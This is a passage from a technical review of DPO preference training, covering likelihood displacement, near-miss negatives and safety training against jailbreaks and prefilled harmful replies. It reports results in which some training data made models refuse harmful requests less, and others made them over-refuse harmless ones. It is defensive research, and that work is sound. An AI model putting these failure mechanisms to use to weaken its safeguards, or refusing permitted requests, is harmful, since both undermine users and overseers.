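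SFT may make the drop in the chosen response's probability worse, but it isn't necessary for it. In another 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues blamed the SFT stage. This is plausible because developers often run SFT on the chosen responses, which makes them likely before preference training begins and leaves them less room to rise. *Stable Preference Optimization* also finds that DPO's updates depend heavily on the initial probabilities. But Razin and colleagues saw the same drop in base models that had never had SFT.

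Cho and colleagues point to the DPO loss itself. They plot it for a chosen response that starts at a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1, and find that it is lowest wherever the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen one. Raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 1 widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by only 0.92, while lowering the rejected probability can widen it without limit. With a small beta, the loss flattens out only after the gap has widened by far more than 0.92, so nearly all of the widening has to come from the rejected response.

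This limit matters most for short answers and for responses that the model has nearly memorized. A long response usually starts with a very low probability, which has plenty of room to rise. The shape of the loss explains why training may neglect the chosen response, but not why that response would become less likely. Lowering the rejected response's probability need not lower the chosen one's unless something connects them, such as similar embeddings, overlapping gradients or spillover from other pairs.

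### Is it better to drop similar pairs?

Razin and colleagues suggest using CHES to remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. They take developers' success in using DPO to improve general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign in that setting, and they leave open whether filtering by CHES would help there.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that removing such pairs discards the information in them. They focus on pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, which they call noisy. For these pairs, they replace DPO with a method that makes small random changes to the model, tests whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. They report better results than existing methods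 on models from five families, along with changes in the probabilities of individual pairs that are consistent with less displacement.

Their measure and edit distance pick out different near misses. In the 17 × 24 example, the log-probability gap from 408 is about 2.4 for the plausible mistake 308 and about 9.1 for the absurd 908. A filter that removed the pairs with the smallest gaps would first drop 308, the mistake the model is most likely to make.

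## What happens when harmful responses are the rejected examples in safety training?

In safety training, the prompt in a preference pair is usually a harmful request, such as asking for help with fraud. The chosen response refuses or answers safely, and the rejected response complies. Developers use these pairs to make a model refuse more reliably, including when users disguise a request to get past its earlier safety training (jailbreaking).

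Pairs of a refusal and a harmful response are easy by edit distance and by reward gap. A two-sentence refusal shares few words with a page of scam instructions, and a judge can easily tell them apart. How hard the pairs are by the model's own probabilities depends on where the harmful responses came from.

### Where the harmful answers come from

Some developers take the harmful rejected responses from a less restricted model. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 harmful prompts to build a DPO baseline. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses, and a version of it retrained to stop refusing wrote the rejected ones. The researchers then ran DPO on the unrestricted version, so the rejected responses were on-policy at the start. For a model that already refuses almost everything, the same responses would have been more like 908 in the multiplication example, an error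 the model hardly ever makes.

Other developers collect harmful answers through red-team testing, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave and record the successful attempts. These answers are the model's own failures, so they are more like 308. Public datasets with safety labels are another source.

### How many pairs are enough?

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, measured how much data DPO needs to make a model safer. They gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and added disguised versions, for a total of 61,830 prompts. They ran four models on the training portion and, for each model, kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer. That answer became the rejected response, and a safe answer from one of two unrelated models became the chosen one. Each model ended up with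 2,153 to 6,410 pairs.

The test prompts used topics and jailbreak styles that did not appear in the training data. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. It agreed with human annotators on 77.7% of the answers they felt able to label, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (75.5%).

Training lowered the share of unsafe answers by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept improving steadily with more data. The largest of these runs would cost about $3 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and $20 for models with 70 or 72 billion. Adding more pairs helped more than adding new topics or jailbreak styles. The model's family also mattered more than its size. After 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B.

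Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues dropped the prompts that a model already refused, so none of their pairs should contain two refusals, which may have mattered a great deal.

### When both responses are refusals

Razin and colleagues kept such pairs in their data. They started with two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each of the prompts they used from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and if both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one. They trained on 85% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

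In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Although this data was meant only to teach refusal, DPO on it made the models less safe. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts.

The cause seems to be the same displacement that Razin and colleagues saw when they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" and the probability of "Yes" rose. Suppose the chosen response is "I cannot help with that" and the rejected one is "I can't assist with this request". Making the rejected refusal less likely also makes the chosen one less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to answers that comply. The reward model's ranking of refusals can't be the main cause, because choosing between them at random gave similar results.

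If Llama refused in its sampled answers at its overall rate of 74.4%, and at least 70% of the pairs had two refusals, then at most 9% of the pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. Between 21% and 26% had two harmful answers. The chosen response in those pairs is harmful, so even successful training on them would make the model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained on the two-refusal pairs and the two-harmful pairs separately, and the refusal rate fell in both cases.

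They then tried three remedies. The first adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen responses. The second replaces the pairs with "gold" ones from SORRY-Bench, which contain human-labelled answers from many models. The third keeps only the 5% of the original pairs whose two responses are least similar by the length-normalised CHES score. The table shows how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed during training.

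| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO, least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the SFT term |

Filtering prevented the loss of safety and raised refusal rates by more than the SFT term did, even though it discarded 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well. Keeping more made refusal rates fall again, which fits the estimate that few pairs had one answer of each kind. The filter mostly removed pairs with two answers of the same kind, because those tended to have the highest CHES scores. A developer might get much of the benefit without CHES by dropping every pair whose answers the judge gave the same label.

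The chosen responses still became much less likely after filtering, yet the models refused more often. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so the probability likely moved to other refusals, a benign displacement. The log-probability of the chosen responses is therefore a poor guide to safety here. Adding the SFT term raised it, but some of those chosen responses were harmful, which may be why the SFT term helped less than filtering.

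### Training refusal and unlearning separately

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO teaches refusal poorly even when the two responses are clearly different. At the beta of 0.5 they used, DPO's weight on a pair falls from one half to 0.007 once the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened by 10. A harmful answer several hundred tokens long can easily lose that much log-probability, so training may almost stop before the refusal has become any more likely. DPO also doesn't control responses outside the pair, so a third answer could gain probability that would otherwise go to the refusal.

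They found signs of this in their trained models. When a reply already began with part of a harmful answer, the DPO model gave refusal words a lower probability than the original model did. DPO also changed the models mostly in the first few tokens of a reply, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks that get past those tokens.

Their method, DOOR, drops the comparison between the two responses and trains on each one separately:

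$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,\,y^-_{<k})+\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^\beta\right)$$

where $r$ is the harmful answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The left term uses SFT to train the model to produce the refusal $y^+$ after a random number of opening tokens from the harmful answer $y^-$. This teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The term keeps its full weight throughout training, however unlikely the harmful answer becomes.

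The right term trains the model to unlearn the harmful answer. It is the DPO loss without the chosen response, an existing method called negative preference optimization. Its gradient is weighted by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this weight is 1 at the start and about 0.013 after the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give the answer. Minimising the probability of harmful answers directly doesn't shrink the gradient in this way, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that it badly damaged the model's abilities.

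Training also includes SFT on ordinary harmless instructions, which makes up 80% of the total loss. A weighted version of DOOR weights each token of the refusal by $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\tau}$, where $\pi^*$ is a model already trained for safety, for instance with DPO, and $\tau$ is a constant. This gives more weight to words such as "cannot" that mark the turn towards refusal.

To create harmful answers, the team removed the safety training from a copy of the model. They paired these answers with safe ones from the intact model and checked the pairs by hand. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The two middle columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the refusal rate on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution.

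| Training | Harmful reply already begun | Multi-turn conversations | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| SFT on refusals, including mid-reply | 7.1 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

Most of the gain over DPO comes from learning to refuse partway through a reply. The model learned this through SFT on refusals, which used the harmful answers only as openings to recover from. Adding unlearning of those answers lowered the attack success rate by only another 1.6 points. Unlearning helped more against one kind of automated attack, cutting its success rate from 14.3% to 9.3%. The rate with DPO was 13.3%.

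None of the methods helped much against multi-turn attacks on Llama. On Gemma-2-2B, weighted DOOR lowered the success rate of these attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%, DPO lowered it to 44.6%, and unweighted DOOR lowered it only to 52.5%. DPO did the most harm to Gemma's general ability, lowering its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 53.6% to 47.8%. Both versions of DOOR kept it above 50%.

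Unlearning rejected responses without comparing them to chosen ones would be riskier when the rejected responses are near misses. When a refusal and a harmful answer share almost no text, a developer can lower the probability of the harmful answer without penalizing the refusal's words. But if the rejected response gave three paragraphs of sound safety advice before one dangerous sentence, the unlearning term would lower the probability of the advice too. DPO compares the two responses, so any opening they share would cancel out.

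### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest another reason why safety training generalises poorly, which is that a model may be much more familiar with one response in a pair than with the other. They measure this with mutual information:

$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y \mid x)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and $H(y \mid x)$ is its uncertainty with the prompt. A high value means that the prompt greatly reduces this uncertainty.

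They computed this for 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, half with harmful requests and half with harmless ones. The value tended to be higher for the safe response when the request was harmful, perhaps because cautious replies follow familiar patterns, and higher for the rejected response when the request was harmless.

To see whether the imbalance matters, the team split the pairs at the median gap in mutual information and ran DPO on each half. The margin grew more on the unbalanced half, but the balanced half produced safer models. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 1.28 points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest's harmful prompts. Judging by the scores, that is about four and eight prompts, respectively, so the evidence is weak.

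Balanced DPO multiplies the log-ratio of each response by its own weight:

$$\lambda^+=\frac{2\,I(x,y^-)^\alpha}{I(x,y^+)^\alpha+I(x,y^-)^\alpha},\qquad \lambda^-=\frac{2\,I(x,y^+)^\alpha}{I(x,y^+)^\alpha+I(x,y^-)^\alpha}$$

The response with the higher mutual information gets the smaller weight, and $\alpha$, set to 1.5, controls how much smaller. If the mutual information is 2 for a refusal and 1 for a harmful answer, the refusal's weight is 0.52 and the harmful answer's is 1.48. Another factor rescales the loss to keep the overall strength of the update the same as in DPO.

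On a typical harmful request, Balanced DPO penalises the harmful answer more and rewards the refusal less. GAW-PO and TD-DPO shift the balance the other way to protect the chosen response. Balanced DPO might therefore be a bad choice for near misses, because a heavy penalty on the rejected response also falls on words it shares with the chosen one.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a safe answer, for the plain requests in StrongReject and for an automated jailbreak.

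| Model | Plain, untrained | Plain, DPO | Plain, balanced | Jailbreak, untrained | Jailbreak, DPO | Jailbreak, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 65.3 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 | 90.9 |

Ordinary DPO made Qwen and Mistral safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to the jailbreak, a problem balanced DPO avoided. Balanced DPO's gain on plain requests to Qwen depends on using both of its changes. The weights alone raised DPO's StrongReject score from 84.0% to 85.3%, and the rescaling alone raised it to 86.6%. The team compared values of $\alpha$ using StrongReject scores on Qwen itself, which probably inflates balanced DPO's score of 92.0%.

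### Refusing harmless requests

If every chosen response in a dataset is a refusal, a model can lower its loss by refusing anything that sounds risky. Balanced DPO's evaluation used only the harmful prompts in XSTest, so some of the method's gain could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested their models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic. Three of the four models refused about as often after training as before. Llama-3.1-70B, the safest of the four, refused more than 20% of these prompts after training on close to 4,000 pairs. The team trained the two large models at ten times the learning rate of the small ones, so size isn't the only difference between the two groups.

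They then added prompts from other public collections to make much larger datasets. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the full OR-Bench set and 70% of its hardest prompts, while Qwen-2.5-72B hardly changed even with 100,000. The added data had no safety labels, so its quality, as well as its quantity, may have contributed to Llama's excessive refusals. For Llama, at least, most of the safety gain comes from a few thousand pairs, far fewer than it takes to make the model refuse too often.

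A model doesn't necessarily become as cautious as the model that wrote its chosen responses. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses and wrongly refused 18.7% of a sample of 100 OR-Bench prompts. The unrestricted model trained on those responses with DPO refused 1.3% before training and 2.7% after 800 steps. But the trained model still gave unsafe answers to 56% of the requests in one harmful set, down from 91%, so it had learned only part of the intended behaviour. Smaller batches made it safer but less helpful on innocuous prompts.

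Zhao, Cai and colleagues found no clear trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Over ten passes through the data, refusals on XSTest did not rise, and with weighted DOOR both refusals and the success rate of attacks fell. The SFT on harmless instructions may explain this, since it kept showing the models requests that they should answer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, by contrast, advise against mixing harmless requests into the training data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe their XSTest figures as refusals of harmless prompts, but 41% is very high for a Llama model before this training, and the count may include the benchmark's harmful prompts.

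Weighted DOOR refused more often on XSTest than plain DOOR did. The team plausibly suggests that this is because the opening tokens of a harmful answer are often harmless in themselves, so training the model to refuse after them can also teach it to refuse after the opening of a harmless answer.

### What would a near miss look like in safety training?

One kind is a partly compliant answer, which opens with a warning or refusal, then gives some of what the user asked for. Another is an over-refusal. If the prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", the chosen response explains the command and the rejected one declines. None of the five studies tested either kind on its own as the rejected response, so what follows is inferred from how the loss works.

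Partly compliant answers might avoid the problem Razin and colleagues had with pairs of refusals, if the developer builds them by editing the chosen refusal. Suppose the chosen response is a two-sentence refusal and the rejected response is the same two sentences followed by the start of a harmful answer. The shared refusal cancels in the DPO loss. The responses first differ where one ends and the other continues, so training makes stopping more likely at that point. If the two refusals were worded differently, the loss would push down the probability of the rejected refusal's wording, as it did on SORRY-Bench.

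Over-refusal pairs resemble the reverse pairs in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, because the same polite refusal can be the chosen response to a harmful request and the rejected response to a harmless one. The proportion of each kind of pair matters, because rejecting refusals on thousands of harmless requests would also make the model somewhat less likely to refuse similar-looking harmful ones.

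These pairs are also harder to label. The annotators who checked Llama-Guard's labels agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time, even on ordinary answers to dangerous requests. Partly compliant answers probably cause more disagreement, so a developer who collects them automatically will probably end up with some acceptable answers among the rejected ones.

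## Which changes to the loss make near-miss pairs safer to train on?

Because the DPO loss fixes only a difference, it pushes the chosen response up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, which can make both less likely when they are similar. Most of the proposed remedies change the balance. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, each training step moves the model's parameters along

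$$a\,g^+-b\,g^-$$

where $a$ is the push on the chosen response and $b$ the push against the rejected one. DPO always has $a=b$. The chosen response becomes more likely if $a\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ is larger than $b\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$. Below, $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities since the start of training.

### Holding the chosen response up

The simplest remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen response:

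$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

This makes $a=\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha$ and leaves $b=\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. As the margin grows, $b$ shrinks towards zero, but $a$ never drops below $\alpha$. Cho and colleagues point out that at the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the SFT term pushes at least ten times as hard as DPO. Training then turns into SFT and can move the model far from the reference model. When they trained on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, the probability of the chosen responses rose towards 1. In their plots, the loss behaved much like DPO when $\alpha$ was 0.1 or less.

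SFT weights from different papers may not be comparable, because the SFT loss can be averaged over tokens or summed over the response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values of the weight $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and got its best AlpacaEval 2 score at 0.03. At 0.5, the weighted SFT term started out about as large as the DPO loss, which starts at 0.693, so the unweighted SFT loss was about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but far too small for the sum over a whole response. On a 200-token response, a weight of 0.5 on the average equals a weight of 0.0025 on the sum.

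The SFT term acts on every token, but displacement may be concentrated in a few. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. The paper's regularisation term uses the low-likelihood tokens, and under DPO it kept the chosen responses about as likely as before.

DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) changes the DPO loss only when the chosen response has fallen below its starting probability. It then subtracts $\lambda\max(0,-\beta\Delta^+)$ from the margin, which makes $a$ equal to $1+\lambda$ times $b$. In a toy task, Cho and colleagues found that this stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it.

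### Limiting the push against the rejected response

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The margin becomes

$$m_B=\beta\left[\Delta^+-\log\left(\lambda e^{\Delta^-}+1-\lambda\right)\right]$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the value that worked best, driving the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most 0.69β to the margin. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. The push against the rejected response starts at half the push on the chosen one and drops below 5% of it once $\Delta^-$ reaches −3.

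Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response's probability never falls below $1-\lambda$ times its starting value if the loss falls at every step. The margin starts at zero, so a lower loss means that $m_B$ is positive, which requires $\Delta^+ > \log(1-\lambda)$. But the proof assumes a dataset with one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while one chosen response loses probability because of training on the others.

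The early stop suits a one-token error. If the model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.06, a fall of 3 in log-probability takes it to about 0.003. In a long rejected response, though, the same fall could come from tiny drops on many shared words, and the error's probability might hardly change.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models, in percent. The models tested on IFEval were trained on UltraFeedback, and those tested on GSM8K were trained on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems.

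| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and chance could explain gaps of this size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with many DPO variants, with five random seeds each. DPO's accuracy on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. DPO-Positive averaged 3.85 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

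SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, divides beta by the ratio of a response's current probability to its starting one. This replaces each log-probability change $\Delta$ in the margin with $\Delta e^{-\Delta}$. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1, the fall counts 2.7 times as much as in DPO. Falls in the rejected response's log-probability also count for more, so at a beta of 0.1, training on a pair nearly stops once $\Delta^-$ reaches about −4. The chosen response's term peaks at $\Delta^+=1$, and beyond that the loss pushes the response back down. This makes SquaredPO a poor fit for a stronger model's corrections, which start out very unlikely and need to rise much further. In tests on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO and had competitive benchmark scores.

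### A smaller penalty for similar responses

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's term by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta^+-f\beta\Delta^-\big)$$

One change to the loss gives every rejected token the weight $f$, as in the uniform-weight control in the GAW-PO experiments. The aim is to reduce the conflict between two similar responses, but $f$ is the same for every pair. Setting $f$ separately for each pair is a suggestion for future work.

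They prove that one step with this loss, compared with one DPO step, adds an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ to the chosen response's log-probability. It also changes the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2)$. For a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback's test pairs, the first amount was positive in 71.4% of cases and the second was negative in 81.7%. A step with this loss therefore usually leaves the chosen response with a higher log-probability than a DPO step does, but with a smaller gap. The formulas also suggest that near misses should benefit more than other pairs, because more similar gradients increase the chosen response's gain and reduce the shortfall in the gap.

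The benchmark results are mixed. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with a factor of $f=0.5$, 6.74 with 0.9 and 6.44 with 0.95. None of ten fixed factors beat DPO on Qwen2-7B, though raising the factor gradually from 0.95 to 1 improved its score from 6.88 to 7.04. DPO-Shift's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO, which means it gave those responses much higher probability. The loss rewards this, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that the model writes better answers. At a factor of 1.05, which penalises the rejected response more than DPO does, the model soon produced unreadable text.

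### Deciding which way each response should move

The APO losses of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues specify a direction for each response. With $r^\pm=\beta\Delta^\pm$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=\sigma(r^-)-\sigma(r^+),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r^+)-\sigma(r^+-r^-)$$

In APO-zero, $a=\beta\,\delta(r^+)$ and $b=\beta\,\delta(r^-)$, where $\delta(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ is 0.25 at zero and shrinks as $z$ moves away from zero. The two pushes are equal at the first step, so APO-zero moves the model in the same direction as DPO and can lower the probability of the chosen response in a near-miss pair. But each push shrinks as the log-probability of its own response moves away from its starting value. If the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 20 and the chosen one's hasn't moved, then at a beta of 0.1 the push on the chosen response is 2.4 times as strong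 as the push against the rejected one, whereas in DPO the two would still be equal.

In APO-down, the upward push on the chosen response is $a=\beta[\delta(r^+-r^-)-\delta(r^+)]$ and the downward push on the rejected response is $b=\beta\,\delta(r^+-r^-)$. At first $a$ is zero, and it becomes negative as the gap between $r^+$ and $r^-$ widens, so training lowers the probability of both responses.

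The best loss depends on how good the chosen responses are compared with the model's own. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, making an 8 more likely would make the model worse, even if the 8 is paired with a 6. About 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On those pairs, averaged over all checkpoints, APO-down raised Llama's scores on the June and August MixEval-Hard questions by 0.64 and 3.52 points, while APO-zero lowered the June score by 1.99 and raised the August score by 1.26. APO-zero did better on the CLAIR revisions, which a stronger model wrote. Since many datasets contain both kinds of pairs, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to pick the loss for each pair, but they did not test this.

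When a near miss is made by spoiling the model's own answer, the chosen response is about as good as what the model already writes, so the pair fits neither case exactly. APO-zero is the safer choice for these pairs because there is no reason to lower the probability of a good answer.

### Learning from similar pairs without the usual gradient

Chen, Chen and colleagues run DPO only on pairs whose two responses differ by more than 3 in log-probability under the reference model. They then train on the remaining low-margin pairs with ComPO, a zeroth-order method, which tests small random changes to the model instead of using derivatives. ComPO first appeared in 2025, and they extended it in September 2026.

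ComPO changes only the model's output layer. For each small batch of pairs, it tests 1,600 or 1,800 changes and combines the results into one direction, favouring changes that, on average, made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It then updates the model using only the largest entries in that direction, about 1% of the total. It skips the update if fewer than a fifth of the changes passed the test.

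This should prevent displacement because, with enough small random changes on one pair, the ones that pass average out to the direction $g^+/\lVert g^+\rVert-g^-/\lVert g^-\rVert$, which is DPO's direction after scaling both gradients to the same length. Displacement on a single pair requires the rejected response's gradient to be longer than the chosen one's, so with equal lengths neither response can move the wrong way. However, 1,600 random changes to about 130 million weights give only a rough estimate of this direction. In one Llama pair, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 0.03 and the rejected one's fell by 0.11.

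The next table compares DPO on all pairs with DPO on the high-margin pairs followed by ComPO on 100 low-margin pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, ComPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, ComPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 9.71 | 11.66 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.79 | 5.77 |
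| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 26.17 | 14.4 | 10.5 | 5.86 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 4.14 | 5.39 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 6.23 | 6.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 35.79 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 7.93 | 8.05 |

The AlpacaEval gains may be smaller than they look. The 26.17 reported for Mistral-7B-Instruct matches the best of five runs in the paper's test of different numbers of random changes. Those runs had a mean of 25.02 and a standard deviation of 0.91, so the typical gain over DPO is about one point. Chen and colleagues suggest that the drop on Arena-Hard reflects shorter answers, since that benchmark doesn't correct for length.

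The 2026 extension also samples the current model's answers, takes smaller steps when the model has drifted from the reference model, and reuses batches that worked. On Gemma-3-4B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 38.30% with DPO, 40.00% with DPO and the original ComPO, and 42.55% with the extension. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other small models.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The reported speed is 600 random changes in about 50 seconds on 30 GPUs, so 100 updates with 1,600 changes each take nearly four hours.

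### The remedies on one near-miss pair

The egg-box pair (48 against 46) illustrates each loss's first step. The example uses the same invented probabilities as before and again assumes that a push on a shared word carries over fully. Each of the six tokens in the shared opening has a probability of 0.8.

The last four columns give changes in log-probability, leaving out a common constant. Beta is 0.1, and the SFT weight is 0.1 on the summed log-probability. The DPO-Positive row uses a penalty of 1 and shows the changes just after the chosen response's log-probability falls below its starting value, because until then DPO-Positive is the same as DPO. The ComPO row uses ComPO's ideal direction.

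| Loss | $a$ | $b$ | The 8 | The 6 | Whole chosen response | Whole rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | +0.16 | −1.84 | −0.24 | −2.44 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 3 | 1 | +0.19 | −2.13 | +2.35 | +0.63 |
| DPO-Positive | 2 | 1 | +0.18 | −1.98 | +1.06 | −0.90 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.09 | −0.99 | +0.53 | −0.45 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.15 | −1.76 | −0.16 | −2.24 |
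| APO-zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.92 | −0.12 | −1.22 |
| APO-down | 0 | 0.5 | +0.07 | −0.85 | −0.77 | −1.99 |
| ComPO | 1 | 0.57 | +0.10 | −1.11 | +0.42 | −0.73 |

Every loss makes the 8 more likely and the 6 less likely. The losses differ mainly in how they treat the tokens that the two responses share. The SFT term makes the rejected response more likely as a whole, because that response shares 16 of its 17 tokens with the chosen one. This does little harm, since the model becomes less likely to write the 6. DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95 hardly differs from DPO, and the factor would have to be below about 0.84 for the chosen response to become more likely.

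### Which remedies have met real near misses?

The tests of Bounded DPO, DPO-Shift and ComPO used general preference or reasoning data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested APO on edited pairs, but the edits were large.

*PVminerLLM2* (2026) compares several losses on pairs with a low edit distance, in a task that involves extracting and categorising what patients say. The SFT model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored about 77 on the main measure, F1, which combines precision and recall. DPO lowered this to 70.2. DPO-Positive, which tries to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, scored 72.4, avoiding only about a third of that drop. Cal-DPO, which has the same aim, scored 66.8, and IPO scored 54.5. The paper's own method reached 81.4, so such pairs can be useful with a suitable method.

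In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tested DPO with an SFT term on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that answers questions about company filings. In 171 of the 549 training pairs, the rejected response was a correct function call with its function name replaced by a wrong one. In the rest, it was a long answer with its figures and dates removed and its length cut by about half. Both loss terms were averaged over tokens, and the SFT weight of 0.5 made $a$ three times $b$ at the start of training.

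The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, apparently because of the SFT term. At least 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones. In the function-call pairs, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 0.14 per token, while the rejected one's fell by 9.7.

The model still got worse at some tasks. Over eight runs, its average accuracy at writing function calls fell from 98.75% to 95.23%. Its accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, which none of the training pairs covered, fell from 93.75% to 63.59%, partly because it invented new categories. Its accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed. Yuan didn't test the loss without the SFT term, so it's unclear which part of the loss caused the declines.

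Of the 45 function calls that the model got wrong only after training, 7 had the wrong function name and 35 had the wrong stock symbol, which is one of the arguments. In each near-miss pair, both responses had the same arguments, which probably came after the swapped function name. DPO penalises shared words that follow an error, so the near misses may have taught the model the right function but lowered its confidence in the rest of the call. The long-answer pairs could also be responsible for these errors.

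## Do harder negatives produce better models?

Making DPO safe for similar pairs is worthwhile only if harder negatives produce better models. A fair test changes the rejected responses and keeps the prompts, chosen responses and loss the same. Few experiments do all of this, and researchers measure hardness in different ways. The evidence for hard negatives is stronger on maths problems, where a program can check the answer, than in open-ended chat.

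### Maths problems

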